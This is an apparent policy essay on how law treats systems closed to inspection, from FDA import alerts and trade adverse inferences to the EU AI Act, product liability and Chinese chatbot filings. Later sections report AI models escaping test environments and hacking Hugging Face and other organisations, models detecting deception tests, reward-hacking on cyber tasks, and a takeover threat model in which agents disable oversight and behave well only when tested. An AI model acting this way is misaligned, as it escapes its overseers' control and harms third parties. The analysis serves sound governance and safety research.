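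A foreign firm that refuses an FDA inspection usually ends up on an import alert, a list of companies whose shipments border officials may detain without examining them. The firm gets off the list by letting inspectors in and satisfying them. The sanction is strong, but it depends on buyers being able to do without the product. The FDA has sometimes exempted medicines in short supply from its import alerts, so a manufacturer that knows its drug is hard to replace has less to fear from refusing.

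### Foreign buyers whose use of US goods cannot be checked

The US Commerce Department controls exports of goods that could have military uses. Its officials visit foreign buyers, before granting a licence or after delivery, to confirm that the buyer is genuine and that the goods are where they should be. If officials cannot complete the check for reasons outside their control, the department may put the buyer on its Unverified List. For example, they may be unable to find the company, the company may be unable to account for the goods, or the host government may refuse to allow the visit.

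Exporters can still sell to a listed company, but they can no longer use the exceptions that let some controlled goods go without a licence. For goods that need no licence, the buyer must first sign a statement about how it will use them and agree to checks. The department takes a company off the list once it has verified the company. Because listing records a failure to verify and not a finding of wrongdoing, it is similar to reporting "unknown" as a result in its own right.

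For years this had little effect on governments that blocked the visits. On 7 October 2022 Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of export enforcement, announced that if a government prevented a requested check for 60 days, the department would start moving the company to the Unverified List. If the government prevented the check for another 60 days, the department would start moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters generally need a licence to send any US-controlled item to a company on that list, and often cannot get one. The department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day of the announcement.

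In December the department removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks with the help of China's commerce ministry, but it moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia had continued to block visits. In August 2023 it removed 33 more companies from the Unverified List, 27 of them Chinese.

The audit dispute left open whether US pressure caused China to give way, and this comparison helps answer that. Both governments faced the same 120-day timetable. China's technology companies still bought a great deal from the US, whereas sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russia off from most of what the stricter list would deny it. A threat to withdraw trade can change a government's mind only if some trade remains. The evidence is not conclusive, since China gave way on audits and export checks within a few months of each other, when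 relations with Washington were improving for other reasons too. But it fits the view that Beijing opened its auditors' files to protect something it valued.

### Adverse inferences in trade cases

Trade law goes further than restricting a company that won't cooperate. It lets officials decide what the missing facts were. Dumping means selling abroad for less than at home, and an importing country may impose a duty to cancel the difference. The margin is

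(home price − export price) / export price

A product that sells for $120 in the exporter's home market and $100 in the US has a dumping margin of 20%. To calculate the margin, the Commerce Department needs the exporter's sales records, but it has no power to search a foreign company's offices for them.

Under 19 U.S.C. 1677e, the department uses the "facts otherwise available" when necessary information is missing, late or impossible to verify. It may choose facts that are bad for the company only if it separately finds that the company failed to cooperate "to the best of its ability", so a missing record alone is not enough. After that finding, it can use a rate from the complaint that US competitors filed, or one it calculated for another company.

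In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), the US appeals court for trade cases held that a company must make the maximum effort it can to cooperate. Poor record-keeping and inattention are no excuse, and the government need not prove that the company meant to obstruct.

Courts have also limited how unfavourable the assumed facts may be. The department gave De Cecco, an Italian pasta maker, a rate of 46.67% taken from its competitors' complaint, though the department's own investigation had discredited that figure. The same court ruled in 2000 that the rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the company's true one, with some increase to deter others from refusing. In 2010 it rejected a rate of 57.64% for Gallant Ocean, a Thai shrimp exporter, because the rate was more than ten times the average for companies that had cooperated.

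An accurate estimate of a company's margin may be too low to deter refusal. Suppose a company's true margin is 20%. If the department assumes a rate of 20%, the company has no reason to answer a long questionnaire, but it does if the department assumes 30%. If its true margin is 80% and the highest rate in the file is 60%, it benefits from refusing. The department would need an even higher rate to make that company cooperate, but the higher the rate, the less plausible it is as an estimate for other companies. In 2015 Congress gave more weight to deterrence by allowing the department to use the highest rate available if the circumstances of the refusal justify it, without having to show what the margin would have been had the company cooperated.

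World Trade Organization rules are more restrained. Article 6.8 of the Anti-Dumping Agreement allows authorities to rely on the facts available when a party refuses access to necessary information or significantly impedes the investigation. Under an annex, they are to treat second-hand information with "special circumspection", though a party that withholds information may still get a worse result. In a dispute over Mexican duties on American rice, the WTO's Appellate Body held in 2005 that authorities must look for the best information available, so they cannot simply pick the most damaging figure.

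The company usually has at least 30 days to answer the first questionnaire. If it receives an adverse rate, it can ask for a review in a later year, cooperate and obtain a new rate. It can also argue its case before a court, which is the most important protection for a company with an innocent excuse. None of the other US regimes gives as much attention to why the information is missing.

### Huawei's open door

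Britain's dealings with Huawei began with the kind of access that those US laws are meant to force. In 2010 Huawei, a Chinese company, opened an evaluation centre in Banbury so that British specialists could examine the equipment it was selling to UK telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but the staff held British security clearances and could read the company's source code. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official reported each year on whether the arrangement worked.

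A telephone mast runs a binary, a string of ones and zeros that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To confirm that the source code she reviewed is the code in the product, an inspector compiles it herself with the same tools and settings and compares the result with the binary Huawei shipped. If the two match bit for bit, her review applies to the product. Engineers call this match binary equivalence.

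The centre could not establish in general that the source code it inspected matched the software in use. Huawei's build process was so complicated and poorly controlled that compiling the same source did not reliably produce the same binary. In 2018 the oversight board said it could give only "limited assurance" that the risks to national security were under control. In a harsher report the next year, it said inspectors had found 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the software for one kind of mobile base station. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws. Huawei could not easily have found every copy, let alone fixed a flaw in all of them.

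The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything. It reported that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority, did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. The inspections were still useful. In 2018 alone they found several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, which the centre passed on to the network operators. Inspectors can find flaws with only a partial view of a product, but they can't vouch for it unless they know they have seen the actual product.

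In Huawei's case, the law set no trigger for action, no deadline and no automatic penalty. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, and in January 2020 British ministers decided to keep it out of the most sensitive parts of the network and limit its share of the rest. In July they told operators to buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027, because a change in US export rules had cut Huawei off from American chip-making technology. The company would have to redesign its products around other components, and the British experts, who already found its equipment difficult to assess, no longer believed they could keep track of the risk.

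Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem, because the copy they test may differ from the one customers use. Comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with one taken from the developer's servers would partly solve this, but only if outsiders could trust the fingerprint from the servers. A law that punished only refusal would not apply to a developer that let every inspector in but could not tell them exactly what it had shipped.

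### When a firm's own government forbids inspection

Each regime treats a willing firm under a hostile government differently:

| Regime | Whose refusal counts | What a willing firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trading ban | A foreign authority's | Hire an auditor that the PCAOB can inspect |
| Drug inspections | The factory's owner, operator or agent | Offer the FDA a reasonable explanation |
| Unverified List | The firm's or its government's | Press its government to allow the check |
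| Adverse facts | Mainly the firm's, but its government's in subsidy cases | Supply the missing facts from other sources |
| Huawei centre | Nobody's, since ministers judge the remaining risk | Improve its engineering, which may not be enough |

The audit law is unusual because its ban applies only when a foreign government blocks the inspection. An auditor that chooses to defy the PCAOB faces ordinary discipline and can lose its registration. Congress wrote the Act for a dispute between governments and used the companies as leverage. A company can in principle avoid the ban by switching auditors, but a large company with most of its business in China would struggle to find an auditor who could do the work without staff and papers there.

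The drug statute, by contrast, appears to cover only refusals by the people who run the factory. It does not mention their government. Congress could have included governments, as it had a year earlier in a food safety law that bars food from a foreign plant if the owner "or the government of the foreign country" refuses entry to US inspectors. A drug maker whose government turned inspectors away at the airport could therefore argue that the company itself had not refused inspection, though the FDA might have other grounds for keeping its products out.

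Trade law has had to decide whether to penalise a company for information that someone else withholds. In a 2001 dispute over Japanese steel, Kawasaki Steel could not get some sales data from an American company it partly owned, which was one of the firms that had asked for the duties. The WTO's Appellate Body held that the US should not have drawn an adverse inference against Kawasaki for data it had tried to obtain. American courts have been less forgiving when a government withholds the information. Fine Furniture, a Shanghai flooring maker, answered the Commerce Department's questions in a subsidy case, but the Chinese government would not explain how it set electricity prices. In 2014 a US appeals court let the department assume that cheap electricity was a subsidy, so the company paid a higher duty.

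That ruling is understandable, because the missing facts concerned the government's own programme and only the government had them. Judges have been more protective of companies that could supply the missing facts themselves. Several Chinese exporters showed that their American customers had never taken loans from a Chinese state bank's subsidy scheme, and the US trade court repeatedly told the department that it could not assume they had merely because the Chinese government had withheld details of the scheme.

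These differences seem less arbitrary if we separate two purposes of a penalty. The first is to protect people from a product that nobody has been able to check. An American who owns shares in a company with an unexamined auditor runs the same risk whether the auditor or Beijing blocked the inspection, so a protective rule can ignore the reason. The second is to draw a conclusion about the firm. Here the reason is essential, because a refusal that the firm did not choose is poor evidence of what it has to hide. US courts ask whether an exporter did its best to comply because the department is about to assume a fact about it. The PCAOB does not have to ask this of an auditor, since the trading ban does not involve any assumption that the company's accounts are false.

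The same distinction applies to the White House's request in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from British testers. Britain could reasonably have limited the use of an unexamined model in its power stations, for example, without concluding that either company had concealed bad results. It is more doubtful that a penalty would have restored access. Beijing gave way when hundreds of its companies stood to lose American investors, but Moscow had little left to lose and did not. Britain is a much smaller market for American AI than the US is for Chinese shares, and British ministers regained access by lobbying.

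## How AI law treats systems closed to inspection

No major AI law treats a model as dangerous just because outsiders cannot examine it. The European Union presumes that very large models are risky, whether they are open or closed, and can fine a developer that refuses access. Its new product liability rules go further, but only after someone has been harmed. In the United States, a developer can usually legally decline outside testing. China requires public chatbots to pass an official review but does not publish the test results.

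### The EU's presumption about large models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, the stricter rules apply to a model if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities". Because testing takes time and access, a model is also presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications.

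A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D the number of tokens in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the line. DeepSeek's V3, a strong Chinese model from December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its developer. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, so the presumption would not cover it.

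*Article 52* of the EU's AI Act requires a model's provider, the company that offers it, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The provider may argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and the provider must test it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

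This presumption is rebuttable, and the burden of uncertainty falls on the provider. A provider that submits no evidence keeps the classification. One that submits only good test results probably keeps it too, because capability tests rarely set an upper limit on what a model can do. A provider would have a better chance of rebutting it if it could show that its model performs far below the leading ones on a wide range of tasks.

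However, the presumption depends on a model's size, not its secrecy, so an open-weight model that anyone can test gets the same classification as a closed model of the same size. A closed model below the threshold avoids the classification unless the Commission designates it, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

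The threshold also depends on a number that providers seldom disclose, so the Commission may not learn that a provider has failed to notify it. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Samuel Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes the broader criticism that the Act turns uncertainty about systemic risk into a flexible legal category instead of resolving it. This description is fair, but a rule for untested models has to work under uncertainty, and a provider can at least calculate whether a model meets a compute threshold before anyone tests it.

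### What the Commission can do if a provider resists

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Its mildest power is to ask for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must give a purpose and a deadline. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

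If the provider's answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In that case the Office does not first have to show that the provider's documents were inadequate.

The access listed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) covers source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, which means at least white-box access. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Without the logs, a provider could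 not learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". An inconclusive evaluation would not obviously meet that standard. For example, evaluators would not have substantiated a danger if the model recognised that it was being tested for deception and they could not tell how it would otherwise behave.

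The European Commission can enforce all these powers with fines. *Article 101* of the Act caps them at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It covers a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer, refuses a required measure or fails to open its model for an evaluation. The Commission can therefore fine a provider for refusing access without showing that the model is dangerous.

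A company determined to keep its secrets may prefer to pay a fine rather than grant access. A provider with €10 billion in turnover, €2 billion of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €300 million for refusing. If it thinks the chance of paying that fine is one in two, the expected cost is €150 million, and it will refuse if secrecy is worth more to it than that. By comparison, losing the EU market would cost it €2 billion in sales each year.

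The Commission can keep a model off the market, but not solely because its provider refuses inspection. The implementing regulation allows this as an urgent interim measure before formal proceedings begin. The Commission needs preliminary grounds for finding an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal might count as the infringement, but the Commission would still need evidence of the urgent risk. The US rule on medicines is stricter, since obstructing an inspector is enough to make the product illegal to sell.

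Imposing a fine also takes time. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider can then challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission usually has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and its investigative steps restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. These deadlines suit a dispute about past conduct better than a decision about a model that its developer may replace within months.

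The articles on access do not excuse a provider whose government forbids it to cooperate. The Commission could consider the prohibition when setting the fine, which must be proportionate, or could conclude that the provider had not acted intentionally or negligently. No case has tested this.

### The first requests

*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In May, KFGO, an American radio station, reported a Commission spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had offered access to its model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Anthropic had not refused, and the Commission could not yet compel either company.

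Two incidents in July made the new powers more urgent. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to officials cited by Euronext, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. He says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, how they monitor their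 use, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv gives the same figure for companies that the Commission asked about copyright, so the safety questions may have gone to far fewer. Some of the copyright requests went to developers that had ignored informal ones. The only consequence for them was a more formal letter. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another and then may fine the company for not answering.

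Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the July incidents. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The Office used Article 91 as intended by not accepting a partial disclosure as complete.

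The Commission asked more questions in November, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as OpenAI had itself reported about GPT-6 Astra. A provider that cannot monitor its model well cannot give the Commission reliable information about it, even if it is willing to answer.

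OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. There is no public report of any provider refusing a formal request, but the Commission has not said whether all the other recipients answered. There is also no public sign that it has used its power to evaluate a model.

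It is also unclear whether the Act covers the July incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

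The second reading would matter for systems that developers use only in-house. A recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, suggests that a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. If the Commission cannot ask about models at that stage, it can demand employee-level access only after employees have stopped being the only users.

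### Whether anyone can check the answers

The unit that would evaluate models is small. It had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the compliance team, out of 145 in the whole AI Office. A parliamentary answer cited in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the safety unit at over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

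Reports differ on whether the EU AI Office will get more staff. McNeil (2026) writes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office is adding 38 people, but Soares says the Commission has only proposed the posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific and probably right. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

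About 40 people can read the leading developers' answers and evaluate a few models, especially with help from outside experts, but they could not test every model above the threshold within a few weeks of its release. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, since those models probably account for most of the severe risk and the Office has no duty to clear every model before its release.

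In November, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA made the same point in an open letter to EU leaders, written with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They noted, according to Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and called on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Without verification, a provider could understate its compute to avoid the presumption of systemic risk, or mislead the Office about test results even while answering every request.

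Maria Federica Martino Lena, a commentator on the Act, thinks access would not be enough either. She points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers decide what "safe" means, when a test is conclusive and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. These teams could see how a developer makes such choices, but the Office would need many more staff.

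The Commission also has sources that a provider doesn't control. It has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and can interview a company's staff during an investigation. An employee could therefore tell it about results that the company left out of its documents.

### Liability when the evidence is out of reach

A person injured by a closed system has to prove that the product was defective, but the developer holds the evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives courts two ways to deal with this. It covers software, including AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market or into service after that date. Products already on sale by then remain under the 1985 directive.

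Suppose an AI system that controls a home's heating overheats a boiler and injures a tenant. Under Article 9, she must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose it, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The tenant must still prove her injury and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

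Even if the developer hands over everything, the tenant might be unable to prove her case, because no expert can tell from a neural network's parameters why it turned up the heat. Article 10 also covers such cases, requiring a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely. The developer can dispute that proof is this difficult, and can rebut either presumption with evidence.

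These two presumptions treat opacity differently. The one for withheld evidence works as a penalty default, giving nondisclosure more weight than it merits as evidence so that developers will disclose. A judge who starts with a 10% chance that the product was defective needs evidence nine times as likely from a defective product as from a sound one to reach 50%. In the earlier example, a developer's silence raised the same 10% only to 17%.

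The presumption for excessive difficulty applies even to a developer that has cooperated fully, so it is not a penalty. It determines who bears the loss when neither side can explain what happened. The claimant must first show that a defect or causal link is likely, so the system's complexity is not enough to win the case. The presumption is one of the few rules in AI law that deals directly with a system nobody can reliably assess.

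But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, and only individuals can claim. A company whose network an AI agent hacked could not claim under it, nor could someone who lost a job because of an unfair algorithm. The directive generally excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also applies only after harm has occurred, which is too late for a catastrophe that could bankrupt the developer.

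A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would also have helped people bring fault-based claims over AI, with its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. The Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* renewed calls for such a law after the summer's incidents, including calls to address who should pay for harm during testing.

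### Decisions that turned on secrecy

Courts and regulators have sometimes acted against a system mainly because they or the people affected could not examine it. These systems were mostly simpler than a frontier model, and the law gave someone a right that they could not exercise because the system was secret.

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to find possible welfare and tax fraud. It combined records from different agencies and flagged people for investigation. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could adapt to them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but it found the system insufficiently transparent and verifiable, and could not check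 the government's description of how SyRI worked.

SyRI's secrecy was nearly decisive in the court's ruling. The court was also concerned about the amount of data involved and the risk of discrimination against people in poorer neighbourhoods, where the government had used the system, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. It concluded that the safeguards were inadequate, partly because the government had not let anyone check the system, and the law authorising SyRI lost its binding force.

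A federal court in Texas faced a similar problem in 2017. Houston's school district used software from SAS to rate teachers by their estimated effect on pupils' test scores. It could dismiss teachers with low ratings. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their ratings. The district admitted that correcting one teacher's rating would require a new analysis for the whole district, which might change every other teacher's rating.

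The judge let the teachers' claim go to trial because the district might have denied them due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, so no court made a final ruling that the system was unlawful. Under the judge's reasoning, however, SAS could keep its method secret, and the district could be made to stop using a secret method for such decisions. This would resolve the conflict over trade secrets by placing the burden on the customer, as the banking rules do.

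Italy's data protection authority acted much faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what personal data its chatbot collected, where it stored them and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

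The authority restricted DeepSeek's service because the company had rejected its right to ask about the data. It had not established that DeepSeek was misusing the data. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of opacity leading directly to a restriction. The open weights of DeepSeek's R1 model did not help, because they contained no information about what the company did with users' conversations on its servers.

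In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle rejected credit applicants to specific reasons, even when the lender uses a complicated model. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act for many lenders, stated in a circular that lenders may not use algorithms that prevent them from giving accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned that ticking the nearest item on a standard form was not enough.

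The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would be unwise to rely on a circular alone. The duty to be able to explain a refusal comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on a circular. It does not give outsiders access to the model, so a lender could meet it with a simple formula kept secret but might fail to meet it with a neural network, even a published one.

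In all these cases, people or their regulator had a legal right to an explanation. A citizen has no comparable right to know whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. A court could draw on SyRI or the Houston case if a government used a closed model to make decisions about individuals, but neither case supports a general ban on closed models.

### Publication and voluntary testing in the United States

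California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

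A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law does not give the state a right to test the model, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, while EU fines can reach 3%. The compute threshold determines only who has to report, and does not establish that a model is risky the way the EU's presumption does.

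The law helps readers distinguish information a developer withheld from information it never wrote down. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is doubtful whether the AI Act applies during that period of internal use. However, the state receives the developer's own summary and cannot test the model.

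New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's law but requires safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days. A US announcement in October 2026 also addressed incident reporting. Incident reports can alert an agency to a failure, but only if somebody notices it, and they do not let outsiders test a model beforehand.

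Federal testing, whether by CAISI or in the Trump administration's security review, remains voluntary, at least officially. A developer that declines faces no fine and no presumption about its model, though the export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in June suggest that it may still face pressure. Because no statute ties such restrictions to refusal, a developer cannot know how far cooperating will protect it, and the public cannot tell whether a restriction was imposed because of danger, secrecy or something else.

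### China's filing system

China requires some AI services to go through an official review before launch. Rules in force since August 2023 apply to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services.

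Technical guidance from 2024 required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for the assessment and sample at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing. The authorities can test the service themselves, and providers must cooperate with inspections by explaining their training data and algorithms.

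China's filing requirement for public chatbots comes close to the EU's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, since a service cannot lawfully launch without a filing. But the review deals mostly with content, including political content, discrimination and privacy, so a model that is very good at hacking could pass. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an in-house model needs no filing.

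Many of the Chinese companies that published no safety results must have submitted some to the government through the filing system, but the regulator publishes the names of approved services and not their test results. The companies' public silence is therefore weak evidence that they ran no tests. It is also weak evidence about dangerous capabilities either way, because the required tests hardly cover them.

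### Presumed risky, fined or left alone

The consequences of being closed to inspection depend on the place, the use and who is asking:

| Situation | What follows |
|---|---|
| EU: a model above 10²⁵ operations | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities, whether open or closed, with extra duties |
| EU: a provider refuses information or access | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
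| EU: a developer withholds evidence in an injury case | The court presumes that the product was defective |
| EU: a high-risk system has no technical documentation | Restriction or withdrawal if the provider does not correct this |
| US: a lender cannot explain a refusal of credit | The lender breaks the law |
| California: a large developer fails to publish the required information | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
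| US: a developer declines federal testing | No legal penalty |
| China: a public chatbot has no filing | It cannot lawfully launch |

The row on high-risk systems refers to AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and exam grading. Under Article 83 of the AI Act, missing technical documentation is a breach. If the breach persists, national authorities must restrict the system, prohibit it or have it withdrawn, and they don't have to show that it is dangerous. The duties for the uses listed in the Act begin only in December 2027. The EU will then treat missing documents more severely for a program that sorts job applications than for a frontier model. The frontier model's provider faces a fine for the same gap, and a recall only if the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate.

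The law puts the least pressure on a developer that cooperates but whose model nobody can reliably assess. The developer can answer every request from the AI Office and give it access to the model's weights, and evaluators may still be unable to establish whether the model would deceive its users. Because the developer has refused nothing, the fines for denying access do not apply. The AI Act still requires it to assess and reduce the risk, but not to withhold the model until someone finds a test that works.

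## Whether opacity alone should trigger restrictions

Some researchers would go further than any current law. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, April 2024) that governments should forbid developers to build certain AI agents at all, because tests are unlikely to uncover the agents' most dangerous tendencies. This is the strongest case for restricting a system that nobody can evaluate. It would apply equally to a developer that gave every inspector full access, so it isn't an argument about secrecy.

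### Agents too capable to test

The proposal concerns "long-term planning agents". Michael Cohen, its lead author, discussed the idea in a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. An agent of this kind prefers one plan to another if it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long period. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to obtain a numerical reward. The argument has five premises:

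1. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind will be very good at obtaining reward.
2. People can withhold the reward or switch the agent off, so it can secure more reward by taking control away from them.
3. No test can safely reveal this tendency. If the agent gets a real chance to escape, it may escape. If the chance is fake, it may notice and behave well.
4. Nobody has another way to show that the agent would decline a real chance.
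5. A mistake could cause human extinction, so governments cannot wait for one before acting.

Cohen and his colleagues conclude that governments should ban such agents above some level of capability and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once better theory showed how to make the agents safe.

The idea that an agent would seize control comes from earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They assume that the agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can, and that it gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. They also assume that it cannot rule out getting a high reward by tampering with the reward signal, that trying this has no large downside, and that a takeover is possible. Evidence from current models only partly supports this argument. The cheating that UK AISI found on its cyber tasks shows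 that models break rules to pursue a score. But cheating on a test is very different from disabling the people who run it, and a model trained with rewards may not come to value reward itself. Cohen accepts that some long-term planners would be harmless, but says nobody knows how to make them.

In 2024 he described language models as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came mostly from imitating human text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) noted that people still outperformed Anthropic's Claude on software tasks taking more than a few hours. Models have since completed the 20-hour attack in "The Last Ones", so agents that plan over long periods now seem less hypothetical.

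Later evidence supports the premise about testing most. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) had already observed that tests of whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe. In July, an OpenAI model under test hacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive called the hack "very weird and unprecedented," according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). The hack shows that developers can't be sure a test environment is sealed. But OpenAI learned something about the model from it and the damage was limited, so a dangerous test of today's models can still be worth running.

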